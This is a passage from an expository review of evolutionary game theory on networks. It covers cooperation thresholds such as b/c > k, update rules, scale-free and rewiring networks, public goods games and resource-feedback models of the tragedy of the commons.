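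In the stag hunt, only stag can spread among players who copy their neighbours, and only hare can spread among players who choose a best reply. Under either rule, the network determines whether the strategy spreads unaided.

Skyrms's 2001 address describes a network on which best-replying players hunt stag about half the time. A central player, the Huntsman, interacts with everyone else and revises much less often than they do. If the Huntsman switches by mistake, in either direction, the others follow within about two rounds. Morris's limit of 1/2 does not apply here because it is for infinite populations in which nobody is linked to more than a fixed number of others.

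In joint work with Robin Pemantle, Skyrms also let players learn whom to meet, and stag hunters then found one another. If players occasionally copied whoever was doing best, stag hunting gradually spread to the whole group. If they instead chose a best reply to the last partner they had met, the group split into stag hunters and hare hunters, who never met each other.

### The prisoner's dilemma, alone and in pairs

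Defection dominates in the prisoner's dilemma, so players who choose a best reply all defect on any network, apart from those who err. The weak version is an exception, because a player surrounded by defectors loses nothing by cooperating. In *Ordering in spatial evolutionary games for pairwise collective strategy updates*, Szabó, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) found that about 23% of players cooperated in the weak version at high T under a noisy best reply. They note that a negative S makes such cooperators rarer.

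The result changes if players sometimes decide together. Das Bairagya, Newton and Chakraborty (2026), in *Collaboration drives phase transitions towards cooperation in prisoner's dilemma*, placed 100 players on a ring, where each has two neighbours, rather than on a square lattice. A cooperator pays a cost c per neighbour and gives each a benefit b. At every step the program picks one player. With probability p, that player and a random neighbour change their strategies jointly if neither loses and at least one gains. Otherwise the player revises alone, and defects.

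If two neighbouring defectors both switch to cooperation, each gains b from the other and loses 2c, because it now also cooperates with its neighbour on the other side. Both benefit if b is above 2c. Below that threshold, everyone ended up defecting. Above it, cooperators survived for any p between 0 and 1, although each of them defected again the next time it revised alone.

Das Bairagya and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the share of cooperators, which matched their simulations closely. It gives about 16% when a tenth of the revisions are joint, 50% when half are, and 73% when nine tenths are. These figures are the same for any b above 2c, because players only check whether a switch raises their payoff, not by how much.

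Their argument extends to any network on which players have k neighbours, where a pair gains by switching together if b is at least kc. This threshold is 4c on the four-neighbour square lattice and 8c on the eight-neighbour one. Larger groups can gain at lower values of b. In a 2×2 block on the four-neighbour lattice, each member has two partners inside the block, so b need only be 2c. These conditions guarantee that cooperators keep reappearing, but they don't determine how many there are on a lattice. The model also assumes that agreeing costs nothing and that both players do what they agreed.

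Szabó and colleagues had simulated joint decisions on a square lattice, where neighbouring pairs tended to adopt strategies that raised their combined income, even if one of them lost. In the weak prisoner's dilemma with K = 0.25, cooperators and defectors formed a chessboard pattern once T exceeded 1.41. Each defector in this pattern exploits four cooperators, who earn nothing. Selfish partners would not agree to that, so the result is of little use for understanding ordinary bargaining.

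Joint decisions also help cooperation in the stag hunt, where both partners can benefit. Two adjacent hare hunters on a straight border of the four-neighbour lattice earn 0.65 each in the example game. If both switched to stag, each would earn 2 − 2 × 0.65 = 0.70, but either one switching alone would earn −0.95. Szabó and colleagues compared three rules and found that joint revision gave cooperators a larger share of stag hunts than copying or individual best reply.

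### Which rule suits which player

On a lattice, players who copy and players who choose a best reply misjudge their situation in different ways. A hare hunter who copies the stag hunter opposite sees that player's payoff of 3.05 but overlooks its five stag-hunting neighbours. After switching, the former hare hunter earns −0.25. A stag hunter who chooses a best reply gains 0.20 by switching to hare, but assumes that its neighbours won't switch. They soon do, and it ends up earning nothing.

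Copying is the natural assumption for organisms that inherit their strategies, since successful neighbours fill vacant sites with their offspring and no calculation is needed. It also suits people who can see who is doing well but not why. Weidenholzer justifies it by a lack of information or by the effort of working out a decision. Best reply needs a player who knows the payoffs and can see what others are doing. Choosing a text editor, Weidenholzer's example of why close contacts can matter more than the whole population, fits these conditions. People know that compatible files are useful and can see what their colleagues use, but they learn little from their colleagues' earnings.

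*Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas* (Takesue, 2026) likewise treats copying as a model of both biological evolution and social learning, and best reply as a model of people who optimise with limited foresight. Roca and colleagues go further and presume that real economic agents are closer to best reply, so that networks matter less to them than the copying models suggest. Their presumption is plausible where the payoffs are public and simple, as in most choices of a technical standard, but less so for a fishing ground or a new crop, where a neighbour's catch or harvest may be the best evidence of what a strategy earns. Experiments with people playing on a lattice can test which rule, if either, they follow.

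## How the number and arrangement of neighbours matter

Simulations of games on lattices usually yield a separate threshold for each combination of lattice, copying rule and noise level. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) gives a threshold that depends only on k, the number of neighbours each player has. It applies to one kind of prisoner's dilemma, and only when payoffs slightly affect which strategies spread.

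The game is the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c per neighbour to give each one a benefit b, and a defector pays nothing. Some lattice studies instead use b for the temptation T. On the usual scale, T = b/(b − c) and S = −c/(b − c), so b = 4c gives T = 1.33 and S = −0.33.

Strategies spread by death-birth updating. At each step a random player dies, and one of its neighbours fills the empty site with a copy of itself. Each neighbour's chance of doing so is proportional to its fitness, 1 − w + w × payoff. The rule can also describe social learning, where a random person reconsiders their strategy and imitates one neighbour, favouring those who do well. Under weak selection w is close to zero, as it would be if the game were one of many influences on success.

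To measure the success of cooperation, Ohtsuki and colleagues put one cooperator at a random site among N − 1 defectors. Copying eventually leaves everybody with the same strategy. If payoffs made no difference, each of the N players would be equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole population, so the cooperator would take over with probability 1/N. Selection favours cooperation if the cooperator's chance of taking over is higher than 1/N.

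### One more cooperating neighbour

Suppose that a cooperator and a defector compete for the same empty site. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. Write q_CC for the chance that one of the cooperator's other neighbours cooperates, and q_CD for the same chance around the defector. Their payoffs are then

$$P_C = b(k-1)q_{CC} - ck, \qquad P_D = b(k-1)q_{CD}.$$

The cooperator has given up some payoff to help each of its k neighbours, including the one who died. Any benefit from the dead player is the same for both competitors, so it cancels. The outcome depends on how many more cooperating neighbours the cooperator has than its competitor.

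Counting pairs of adjacent cooperators gives the answer. Under weak selection the share of cooperators changes very slowly, while the number of such pairs soon settles at a level where gains and losses balance. New pairs form when a cooperator's offspring replaces a dead defector. The newcomer's parent is a neighbour that certainly cooperates, and each of the other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability q_CD, because until now they surrounded a defector. The newcomer therefore adds 1 + (k − 1)q_CD pairs on average. Pairs disappear when a defector's offspring replaces a dead cooperator. One neighbour, the parent, certainly defects, and each of the others cooperates with probability q_CC, so (k − 1)q_CC pairs are lost. Both events need a cooperator next to a defector, and without selection they are equally frequent. Gains and losses balance when

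$$(k-1)q_{CC} = 1 + (k-1)q_{CD}.$$

The cooperator thus has, on average, exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. Its lead is b − ck, which is positive if

$$\frac{b}{c} > k.$$

The benefit must be more than four times the cost on the four-neighbour lattice and more than eight times on the eight-neighbour one.

This calculation treats the network as an endlessly branching tree. Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the resulting rule on rings, lattices and random networks of 100 and 500 players, with a million runs for each setting and w = 0.01. The rule fitted well, and better for 500 players than for 100. When k was 10, cooperators needed a noticeably higher ratio than the rule predicts.

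### When birth comes first

Birth-death updating reverses the order. A player reproduces with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. A border between strategies now moves according to which of two adjacent players reproduces. Among its other k − 1 neighbours, the cooperator still has one more cooperator than the defector does, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore have the same number of cooperating neighbours and receive equal benefits, so the cooperator's payoff is lower by its costs, ck. Under weak selection, this rule never favours cooperation, however large b is.

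Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, found that noisy copying gives the same result, because it also compares two adjacent players. A third rule lets the player who reconsiders keep its own strategy, with a probability proportional to its fitness. This raises the threshold from k to k + 2.

These results can change when payoffs have more influence on which strategies spread. On the eight-neighbour lattice, Fu and colleagues found that cooperators spread once the benefit was about 6.7 times the cost, although their players also compared themselves with one neighbour at a time. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) illustrates the effect of selection strength on a 100×100 lattice with T = 1.7, S = 0 and death-birth updating. At a selection strength of 0.01, where the rule b/c > k applies, strategies drifted almost as if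 payoffs did not exist, and one soon took over. At 0.1, cooperators and defectors coexisted, as in most of the physicists' simulations.

### Small populations

Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, give an exact condition for finite networks. If each of N players has k equally strong ties, death-birth updating favours cooperation under weak selection when

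$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{N-2}{N/k-2}.$$

A four-neighbour lattice of 25 by 25 sites has 625 players, so the threshold is 623/154.25, or about 4.04. On a lattice of 4 by 4 sites it is 14/2 = 7. If those 16 players had eight neighbours each, the denominator would be zero and no benefit would be large enough to favour cooperation. The same is true whenever each player has half the population or more as neighbours.

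The formula also explains why the simulations with k = 10 departed from the simple rule. It gives a threshold of 12.25 for 100 players and 10.4 for 500.

### Any fixed network

In most real networks, people have different numbers of neighbours. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, found the weak-selection threshold for any fixed network, including networks with ties of unequal strength. In their model, each player's payoff is the average over its neighbours.

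The method takes two players and traces backwards in time whose strategy each one copied, whom that player had copied, and so on. Each line of ancestors moves over the network like a random walk. Where the lines meet, the two players have a common ancestor, from whom both inherited the same strategy. The expected time until the lines meet equals the expected time during which the two players have different strategies. Let t_n be this expected time for two players at opposite ends of a random walk of n steps.

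A cooperator's rivals for an empty site are two steps away from it, on the far side of the site. A rival avoids the cost c while it defects, for a time t₂. In return, the cooperator has cooperating neighbours for longer than the rival does, by t₃ − t₁. Cooperation is favourable when the extra benefit exceeds the extra cost, which gives

$$\left(\frac{b}{c}\right)^* = \frac{t_2}{t_3-t_1}.$$

If every player has k equal ties, the three times are t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N + N/k − 3, which give the formula for small populations. For the 4×4 lattice, the times are 15, 14 and 17.

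Strong ties between pairs help cooperators most. Suppose each player in a large population has one tie of strength w and m ties of strength 1. The threshold is (w + m)²/(w² + m). With three weak ties and w = 1, this is the familiar 4. Raising w to 10 lowers it to 1.64, even though each player still has four neighbours. The threshold depends on the chance that a neighbour you pick at random, in proportion to the strength of your ties, would pick you in return.

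Small changes to a network can greatly change the threshold. A star, in which one hub is the only neighbour of all the other players, never favours cooperation, because every walk of odd length has the hub at one end and another player at the other, so t₃ equals t₁. Joining the hubs of two large stars lowers the threshold to 2.5. Joining all the hubs of many stars lowers it to 1.5, which is below the average of 2 neighbours per player.

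Such cases are unusual. Allen and colleagues calculated the threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players. In 71% of them, a large enough benefit could favour cooperation, and the required benefit-to-cost ratio always exceeded the average number of neighbours. Two networks can have different thresholds even if their players have the same numbers of neighbours. In simulations, the formula for the threshold stayed accurate for costs of up to 2.5% of fitness.

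The calculation has an unknown for every pair of players, and Wang and colleagues report that 1,000 players are too many for an ordinary laptop. *Meeting times on graphs in near-cubic time* (2026) offers a faster method and applies it to eight Facebook networks of 762 to 2,312 people, who have between 39 and 83 friends on average. For an email network, the threshold was about 5% higher than in all 100 versions that shuffled the links but kept everybody's number of contacts the same, so the arrangement of the links had a small effect there. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) extends the method to games that change as people play them, which requires tracing three lines of ancestors at once.

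The threshold is the point where selection begins to favour cooperators. It doesn't measure how strongly selection favours them beyond that point, so a network with a lower threshold is not better for every game. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) makes this point using two networks of 50 players.

Unequal ties can favour cooperation even under birth-death updating. Allen, Lippner and Nowak proved that cooperation never gains under this rule if every player's tie strengths add up to the same total. Chowdhury (2026), in *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks*, dropped that restriction. The paper proves that for any b/c above 1, some choice of tie strengths favours cooperation on any network of at least six sites with a path through all of them.

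Chowdhury's construction relies on sites where players are rarely replaced by others' offspring. A player on such a site spreads its strategy to a few followers, and the group then stays uniform for a long time. In effect, a group of cooperators, each earning b − c, competes with a group of defectors, who earn nothing. A square lattice meets the condition because a path can wind through all its rows. But the threshold gets close to 1 only if some ties are enormously stronger than others, so the result has little bearing on a lattice with equal ties.

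### The same theory for the stag hunt

Ohtsuki and Nowak's modified game, in which S + Δ replaces S and T − Δ replaces T, covers the stag hunt under these update rules too. The Δ for birth-death updating is the same as for noisy copying, but for death-birth updating it is

$$\Delta = \frac{(k+1)+S-T}{(k+1)(k-2)}.$$

The term k + 1 is the payoff for mutual cooperation, R = 1, multiplied by k + 1. Players on a network meet others with the same strategy more often than they would by chance, and death-birth updating gives these meetings the most weight.

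For the stag hunt with T = 0.65 and S = −0.65, whose well-mixed threshold is 65%, the modified games have these thresholds:

| Rule | Four neighbours | Eight neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | 28% | 51% |
| Imitation, own strategy included | 43% | 54% |
| Birth-death or noisy copying | 80% | 70% |

On a four-neighbour network, stag would therefore win from an even start under either of the first two rules and lose under the others. Whether the network helps or hurts stag, its effect shrinks as the number of neighbours, k, grows.

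One can also compare the chance that a single stag hunter takes over a population of hare hunters with the chance of the reverse. In a large population with death-birth updating, the stag hunter's chance is higher if

$$T - S < \frac{k+1}{k-1}.$$

The limit on T − S is 5/3 with four neighbours and 9/7 with eight, compared with 1 in a well-mixed population. The same condition applies to the prisoner's dilemma. In the donation game, T − S equals (b + c)/(b − c), so the condition reduces to b/c > k, where k is the number of neighbours.

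Other prisoner's dilemmas can turn into a different game. When every player has three neighbours and strategies spread by death-birth updating, the dilemma with R = 5, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 1 becomes a snowdrift game, and cooperators and defectors coexist in equal numbers. Under the same conditions, the dilemma with R = 15, S = 0, T = 16 and P = 8 becomes a stag hunt, and cooperation takes over if more than 5/7 of the players cooperate at the start.

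### Fixed partners or triangles?

Cohen's group attributed the lattice's benefit to cooperation to fixed partners, while Ifti's group attributed it to triangles of neighbours. Roca and colleagues traced this disagreement to the number of neighbours in each study. The weak-selection theory gives another reason why both groups could be right.

Under death-birth updating, the exact threshold for the donation game depends on the population size N and the number of neighbours k, but not on the clustering coefficient. An eight-neighbour lattice therefore has the same threshold as a random network of the same size with eight neighbours per player, although the lattice has many more triangles. In both, a randomly picked neighbour who then picks one of their own neighbours at random picks you with probability 1/k. Fixed neighbours are enough for selection to favour cooperation above the threshold,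 even without clustering.

Triangles matter when payoffs strongly influence which strategies spread, as in Segovia-Martin's comparison of the same two networks under copy-the-best. They also matter in games played by whole groups. According to Wang and colleagues, the exact threshold for the public goods game depends on the clustering coefficient even under weak selection. The pair approximation misses this dependence because it ignores triangles.

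Fixed partners are not enough to sustain cooperation if people play with one set of neighbours and copy another. *Coevolutionary games* (Perc and Szolnoki, 2009) lists overlap between the networks for playing and copying among the conditions that help cooperation. In the derivation of b/c > k, a newcomer that copies a cooperator gains an extra cooperating neighbour because it also plays with the neighbour it copied.

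### Long-distance links and empty sites

Reconnecting a few links of a lattice to distant sites, while everyone keeps the same number of neighbours, does not change the weak-selection threshold for the donation game, because N and k stay the same. Adding long-distance links without removing any old ones raises k and so makes cooperation harder. Under stronger selection, the position of the links matters too. In Szolnoki and Perc's simulations, long-range links helped defectors.

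Empty sites change the question as well as the answer. Minus van Baalen and David Rand (1998) studied a lattice on which each site is empty or holds a cooperator or a defector, and players are born, die and migrate. Ohtsuki and colleagues derive from that model the condition for a few cooperators to start spreading among defectors when nobody migrates:

$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{k^2}{k-1}.$$

Van Baalen and Rand's condition requires b/c to exceed 5.3 for four neighbours and 9.1 for eight, which is somewhat stricter than b/c > k. It is about whether rare cooperators increase, whereas b/c > k is about what happens to a single cooperator's descendants up to the point where one strategy has taken over.

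### Players with very many neighbours

In a scale-free network, most players have few neighbours and a handful, the hubs, have a great many. Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported in 2005 that such networks sustain far more cooperation than lattices. In their model, a player x compares itself with a random neighbour y and, if y earned more, copies it with probability

$$\frac{\Pi_y - \Pi_x}{(T-S)\,k_{\max}},$$

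where Π is the total payoff from all neighbours and k_max is the larger of the two players' numbers of neighbours.

In the weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5, a cooperating hub with 20 neighbours, ten of whom cooperate, earns 10. A defector with two neighbours, both cooperators, earns 3. If the defector compares itself with the hub, it copies the hub with probability 7/30, or 23%, and switching to cooperation raises the hub's earnings. A defecting hub in the same position would earn 15, and its neighbours would copy it too. But each neighbour that switches to defection lowers the hub's earnings by 1.5, and once all its neighbours defect, the hub earns nothing.

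The argument assumes that players add up their payoffs. If they average them instead, the cooperating hub earns 0.5 per neighbour and the defector 1.5, so the defector has no reason to copy the hub. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, compared scale-free networks with the four-neighbour lattice across the whole range of S and T. With added payoffs, the scale-free networks produced more cooperation. When payoffs were averaged, the increase was much smaller, and in part of the range these networks produced less cooperation than the lattice.

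On a star with n outer players, when payoffs are averaged, a cooperating outer player bears the full cost c but raises the hub's average by only b/n. Most players therefore face a cost-to-benefit ratio n times the original. Maciejewski and colleagues conclude that averaging makes players in different positions play different games, and that only adding payoffs allows a fair comparison between networks.

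When each player's payoffs are summed over its neighbours, adding a constant to every entry in the payoff table changes the result, as Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009) point out. Adding 1 to each entry gives a hub with 20 neighbours 20 more points and a player with two neighbours 2 more. No best reply changes, but the hub becomes much more attractive to copy. On a lattice everybody gains the same amount, so the usual convention of setting P = 0 makes no difference there, but on a scale-free network it affects the result. Luthi and colleagues still found some cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt when they used a corrected payoff scheme that removes this dependence.

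A hub also needs time to play with all its neighbours. Maciejewski and colleagues let individual interactions and strategy changes happen at random times. When players interacted rarely between strategy changes, scale-free networks supported more cooperation than lattices. When they interacted often, the two kinds of network hardly differed, because some players on the lattice also had many more interactions than others. Adding up a player's payoffs is reasonable if each contact brings separate income and hubs have time for all their contacts, as a busy trader might.

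### Ties that players can cut

The networks discussed so far stay fixed while strategies change. In *Evolution of Cooperation and Coordination in a Dynamically Networked Society*, Pestelacci, Tomassini and Luthi (2008) let both the network and the strategies change. They placed 1,000 players, half of them cooperators, on a random network with an average of 5, 10 or 20 neighbours. Each player rates each of its ties between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. The rating rises when the neighbour cooperates and falls when the neighbour defects.

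On its turn, a player copies a neighbour with probability 1 − q, under a replicator rule corrected for unequal numbers of neighbours. With probability q it considers cutting a tie instead. It is more likely to try to cut one when its average rating is low, and it usually picks a tie that it rates poorly. The neighbour can refuse, and is more likely to do so if the two rate each other highly. A player that cuts a tie looks for a replacement among the neighbours of its trusted neighbours, and turns to a random stranger only if that fails.

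In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation took over in a small part of the range of payoffs. That part grew as q rose, and shrank as the average number of neighbours increased. At q = 0.5 and 0.8, players cooperated clearly more than they did on the fixed networks the group had studied before.

Cooperation also increased in the stag hunt. With T = 0.5 and S = −0.5, a well-mixed population that starts with half its members cooperating is exactly at the threshold between cooperation and defection. When q was 0.2, cooperation prevailed about half the time. At the two higher values of q, everyone ended up hunting stag.

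Players who replaced a lost contact with a neighbour's neighbour created triangles, and the clustering coefficient rose well above its initial 0.01 where cooperation succeeded. Where cooperation was possible but hard to reach, some cooperators also acquired unusually many neighbours. Once everybody cooperated, the ties hardly changed, but populations of defectors kept cutting and replacing theirs indefinitely because every new partner also defected.

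Faster rewiring also helps cooperators in other models with different rules for cutting ties. In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, a dissatisfied player replaces a defecting partner with one of that partner's neighbours. Perc and Szolnoki warn that a rule that simply joins cooperators to cooperators would make the cooperators' success unsurprising. Pestelacci and colleagues avoid the crudest version of such a rule, because cooperators and defectors follow the same rule and any tie can break. But both kinds of player prefer cooperating neighbours, so the rule still punishes defectors by taking away their partners, which cannot happen on a fixed lattice.

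## The tragedy of the commons on a lattice

The games so far have two players and fixed payoffs. A real pasture has many users, and its condition depends on how they use it. Lattice models have mostly treated these two features separately. In public goods games, a whole group plays together but the payoffs stay fixed, while in feedback models, players still meet in pairs but the payoffs change with the state of a resource.

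The two kinds of model also correspond to different problems. Li, Liu and Tu (2026), in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, define a common resource by two properties: what one user takes is no longer there for the others, and keeping people out is very costly. A public good, such as a dyke, has only the second property. One household's protection doesn't reduce another's, but the village may never raise the money to build the dyke. Nobody needs to pay for the fish in a lake, but every fish caught is one fewer for the other fishers and for next year's stock.

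### Paying into a shared pot

In the public goods game, each of G players either pays 1 into a pot (cooperates) or pays nothing (defects). The money in the pot grows by a factor r, and all G players share it equally, so each receives rm/G if m players pay. A player who pays adds r/G to its own share at a cost of 1, so paying loses money whenever r is below G. Yet if everybody pays, each player gains r − 1.

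With five players and r = 3, for example, each player earns 2 if all cooperate. If one defects, it earns 2.4 and the other four earn 1.4 each. Within one group, a defector earns exactly 1 more than a cooperator for any value of r. With two players, the game is the donation game with benefit r/2 and cost 1 − r/2.

On the four-neighbour lattice, each player and its four neighbours form a group of five. Each player therefore belongs to five groups, its own and those centred on its neighbours, and a cooperator contributes 1 to each of them. The five groups together contain 13 players, so a player's earnings also depend on players who are not its neighbours.

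Take a straight border between cooperators and defectors. For a cooperator on the border, the groups centred on itself and on the cooperators to its left and right contain four cooperators each. The group centred on the cooperator behind it contains five, and the group centred on the defector in front contains one. The total is 18, so the cooperator earns 18r/5 − 5. The same count for the defector opposite gives 7, so it earns 7r/5. The cooperator is ahead if

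$$r > \frac{25}{11} \approx 2.27.$$

In a well-mixed population, cooperators need r to be above 5.

This threshold is too optimistic when copying involves chance, because the border does not stay straight. Suppose a defector has taken over one site in the cooperators' front row. It earns 2.6r, while the cooperators on either side earn 3.2r − 5, so it earns more than they do unless r is above 25/3, or about 8.3. The cooperator behind it earns 4.4r − 5, which is more than the defector earns once r is above about 2.8. Between these two values of r, the defector may convert the players beside it or copy the one behind it, depending on which comparison happens first.

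Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, simulated this game under noisy copying on lattices of 400 to 1,600 sites a side. As in the weak prisoner's dilemma, they found one value of r above which cooperators survive and a higher one above which they take over. Later papers on the same model put these thresholds at about 3.74 and 5.49 for K = 0.5. The lattice therefore lets cooperators survive at values of r well below 5, where a well-mixed population would lose them.

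The second threshold is above 5, so for r between 5 and 5.49 some players keep defecting although each would earn more by contributing. They do so because players copy those who earn more instead of working out which choice would earn them the most. A lone defector among cooperators earns 4r, and the cooperators next to it earn 4.6r − 5. At r = 5.2 these are 20.8 and 18.9, so the neighbours tend to copy the defector, even though the defector would earn more by contributing.

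Szolnoki and colleagues also compared groups of five with pairs, dividing r and K by the group size G to put both on the same scale. Cooperators survived at a lower r/G in the larger groups but needed a slightly higher r/G to take over. With pairs on the four-neighbour lattice, cooperators did best at a moderate noise level, as in the prisoner's dilemma on the same lattice, but with groups of five the threshold for survival was lowest as the noise approached zero.

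They attribute this to shared membership, which links players who are not neighbours. On the four-neighbour lattice, the players to the north and east of a site have no direct link, but in a group of five they share a pot. The groups thus supply the triangles that the lattice lacks. When Szolnoki and colleagues used a triangular lattice, which already has overlapping triangles, larger groups shifted the thresholds but did not change how the thresholds depended on noise.

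### Opting out, punishing and sharing by merit

Some models add a third option, refusing to play. Szabó and Hauert (2002), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, studied the weak prisoner's dilemma on the four-neighbour lattice with "loners", who take this option. A loner and its opponent each receive a fixed 0.3, more than each player gets from mutual defection but less than from mutual cooperation.

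Each strategy can then invade one of the others. Defectors exploit cooperators until hardly any cooperators are left. A loner among defectors earns 1.2 from its four neighbours, while defectors with only defecting neighbours earn nothing, so loners take over. Two adjacent cooperators among loners earn 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 each, while the loners still earn 1.2, so cooperation can start again.

In a well-mixed population, this cycle always ended with everyone a loner. On the lattice, all three strategies persisted in moving patches, and players earned more on average than they would have as loners. At T = 1.5 and K = 0.1, the shares settled at steady values, whereas without loners, cooperators on this lattice die out before T reaches 1.1 at any noise level. A higher T led to fewer defectors and more loners, because loners spread by replacing defectors.

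The patches depend on the lattice as well as on fixed partners. On a random network where each player had four neighbours, the shares of the three strategies rose and fell in regular cycles when T was above 1.485. When T was above about 1.82, the swings became so large that one strategy died out.

Punishment is another remedy, but it lowers the punisher's own payoff. Cooperators who contribute to the pot but leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish, which economists call the second-order free-rider problem. On a lattice, the two kinds of cooperator can end up in separate clusters. Helbing, Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2010), in *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions*, found that cooperators who punished could then eliminate those who did not. Non-punishers in separate clusters no longer benefit from the punishers' efforts,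 and each kind faces the defectors on its own border, where the punishers hold out better.

A group can also reward cooperators by how it divides the pot. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Performance appraisal promotes cooperation in spatial public goods games*, divided part of the pot according to scores that players received from their neighbours. Cooperators got positive scores and defectors negative ones, and the lowest scorer in each group received nothing from that part. Cooperation appeared only when r was above about 3.4 with equal sharing, but about 2.0 was enough when 40% of the pot depended on the scores. In both cases, players were also more likely to copy others with good reputations, so 3.4 is not a threshold for the plain game.

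### A resource that empties and refills

A public goods game starts each round with the same r, but a fish stock depends on earlier fishing. In the standard fishery model that Li, Liu and Tu describe, new boats keep arriving until nobody makes a profit, and total fishing effort is then exactly twice the level that would be most profitable for the group. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, point out that the reward for fishing hard depends on the stock, and the stock depends on how many people fish hard.

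Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, built this loop into the replicator equation. Let n be the state of the resource, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full), and x the share of cooperators. The resource has one payoff table when it is full and another when it is empty, and in between the payoffs are a weighted average of the two. The state of the resource changes according to

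$$\frac{dn}{dt} = n(1-n)\,[\theta x - (1-x)],$$

where θ measures how much faster a cooperator restores the resource than a defector degrades it. With θ = 2, the resource recovers when more than a third of the players cooperate and declines when fewer do.

Lin and Weitz (2019), in *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons*, use this value of θ and, for the full resource, the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. For the empty resource, let a be what a player gains by cooperating instead of defecting when its partner cooperates, and b the same gain when its partner defects. The cooperators' lead over the defectors is then

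$$f_C - f_D = (1-n)\,[ax + b(1-x)] - n(1+x).$$

If a and b are both positive, cooperators earn more than defectors when the resource is empty, and defectors earn more when it is full. Defectors therefore spread when the resource is full, and they deplete it. Once it is low, cooperators become common again, the resource recovers, and the defectors return.

With these payoffs, these swings shrink if a is less than 2b, and the population settles with a third of the players cooperating. With a = b = 1, for example, the resource ends up 43% full. If a is more than 2b, each swing is larger than the one before, and the system spends longer and longer close to its extremes. Weitz and colleagues call this the oscillating tragedy of the commons. In a finite population, such swings end when one strategy dies out by chance.

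If b is negative, a few cooperators cannot spread among defectors once the resource is empty, and a well-mixed population ends with an empty resource and no cooperators. To avoid this, a cooperator must get a higher payoff than a defector even when the resource is exhausted and everybody else is still degrading it. In Georgia Tech's *Game Theory Shows How Tragedies of the Commons Might be Averted*, Weitz said that "idealism matters" because a small group of cooperators can change the environment for everyone. In the model, however, the group succeeds only if its members also get a higher payoff from cooperating than from defecting.

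### Where the resource is

On a lattice, the resource can be plentiful in one place and exhausted in another. Lin and Weitz placed 10,000 players on the four-neighbour lattice and gave each site its own resource level. Players who earned more in a game with one neighbour reproduced more often, and their offspring replaced a random neighbour. The resource either stayed where it was, spread slowly to adjacent sites or evened out instantly across the lattice. These cases correspond roughly to grass, something that seeps through soil, and fish that swim everywhere.

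Lin and Weitz ran 1,681 payoff tables for the empty resource 20 times in each setting. Compared with a well-mixed population, the lattice helped when the game at an empty resource was a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching its partner (a positive, b negative). Cooperators that started in clusters could sometimes save the resource in this game, which would require a positive b in a well-mixed population. The lattice made things worse when the game was a snowdrift game (a negative, b positive). Lattices also help in the stag hunt and make things worse in the snowdrift game when payoffs are fixed and players copy their neighbours.

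Their count of successes is generous. They classified a tragedy as averted if the resource averaged more than 1% of its maximum towards the end of the run and its swings were not close to the largest possible, so a lake with 2% of its fish left would count as saved.

Lin and Weitz followed the pattern over time for one coordination game (a = 1.5, b = −0.5). When the resource stayed in place, cooperators spread outwards in a ring, leaving behind a restored resource that defectors then invaded. When the resource spread slowly, small groups of cooperators moved around and divided, with defectors chasing them. When it evened out instantly, one large cluster of cooperators grew and shrank by increasing amounts until it died out.

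A resource that stays close to the people who restore it gives cooperators a benefit that distant defectors cannot take. If the resource instantly evens out across the lattice, defectors everywhere profit from the cooperators' restraint, and all sites fill and empty together. Lin and Weitz saw lasting large swings on the lattice only in this second case. But *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024) reports an oscillating tragedy in a lattice prisoner's dilemma where resources vary from place to place, so large swings can occur even when the resource is not the same everywhere.

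### Does a lattice rule out full defection?

Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, conclude that clustering on a lattice removes the state in which everybody defects, and that some cooperation remains in every type of game they studied.

Their model has no separate stock, since the state of the environment depends only on how many players cooperate at that moment. If everybody cooperates, the payoffs are the ordinary R, S, T and P. If nobody does, cooperators receive the payoffs that defectors would normally get, and vice versa. In between, the payoffs are a weighted average of the two. The cooperators' payoff advantage is therefore its ordinary value multiplied by 2x − 1, where x is the fraction of players who cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma that ordinary value is negative, so cooperators earn more than defectors whenever x is below one half,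 and a well-mixed population always settles at one half.

Chen and colleagues ran noisy copying with K = 0.01 on a four-neighbour lattice of 100 by 100 sites. They fixed R at 3 and S at 1, and tried P = 0 and P = 2 with various values of T. The table compares the final share of cooperators on the lattice with the share the replicator equation gives for a well-mixed population.

| Payoffs | Well-mixed, few cooperators at first | Well-mixed, many at first | Lattice |
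|---|---|---|---|
| P = 0, T = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 if more than 10% cooperate at first |
| P = 0, T = 3.5 | 0 | 0.67 | About 0.20, or 0.04 from a low start |
| P = 0, T = 4.5 | 0 | 0.50 | About 0.15, or 0.02 from a low start |
| P = 2, T = 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| P = 2, T = 2.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
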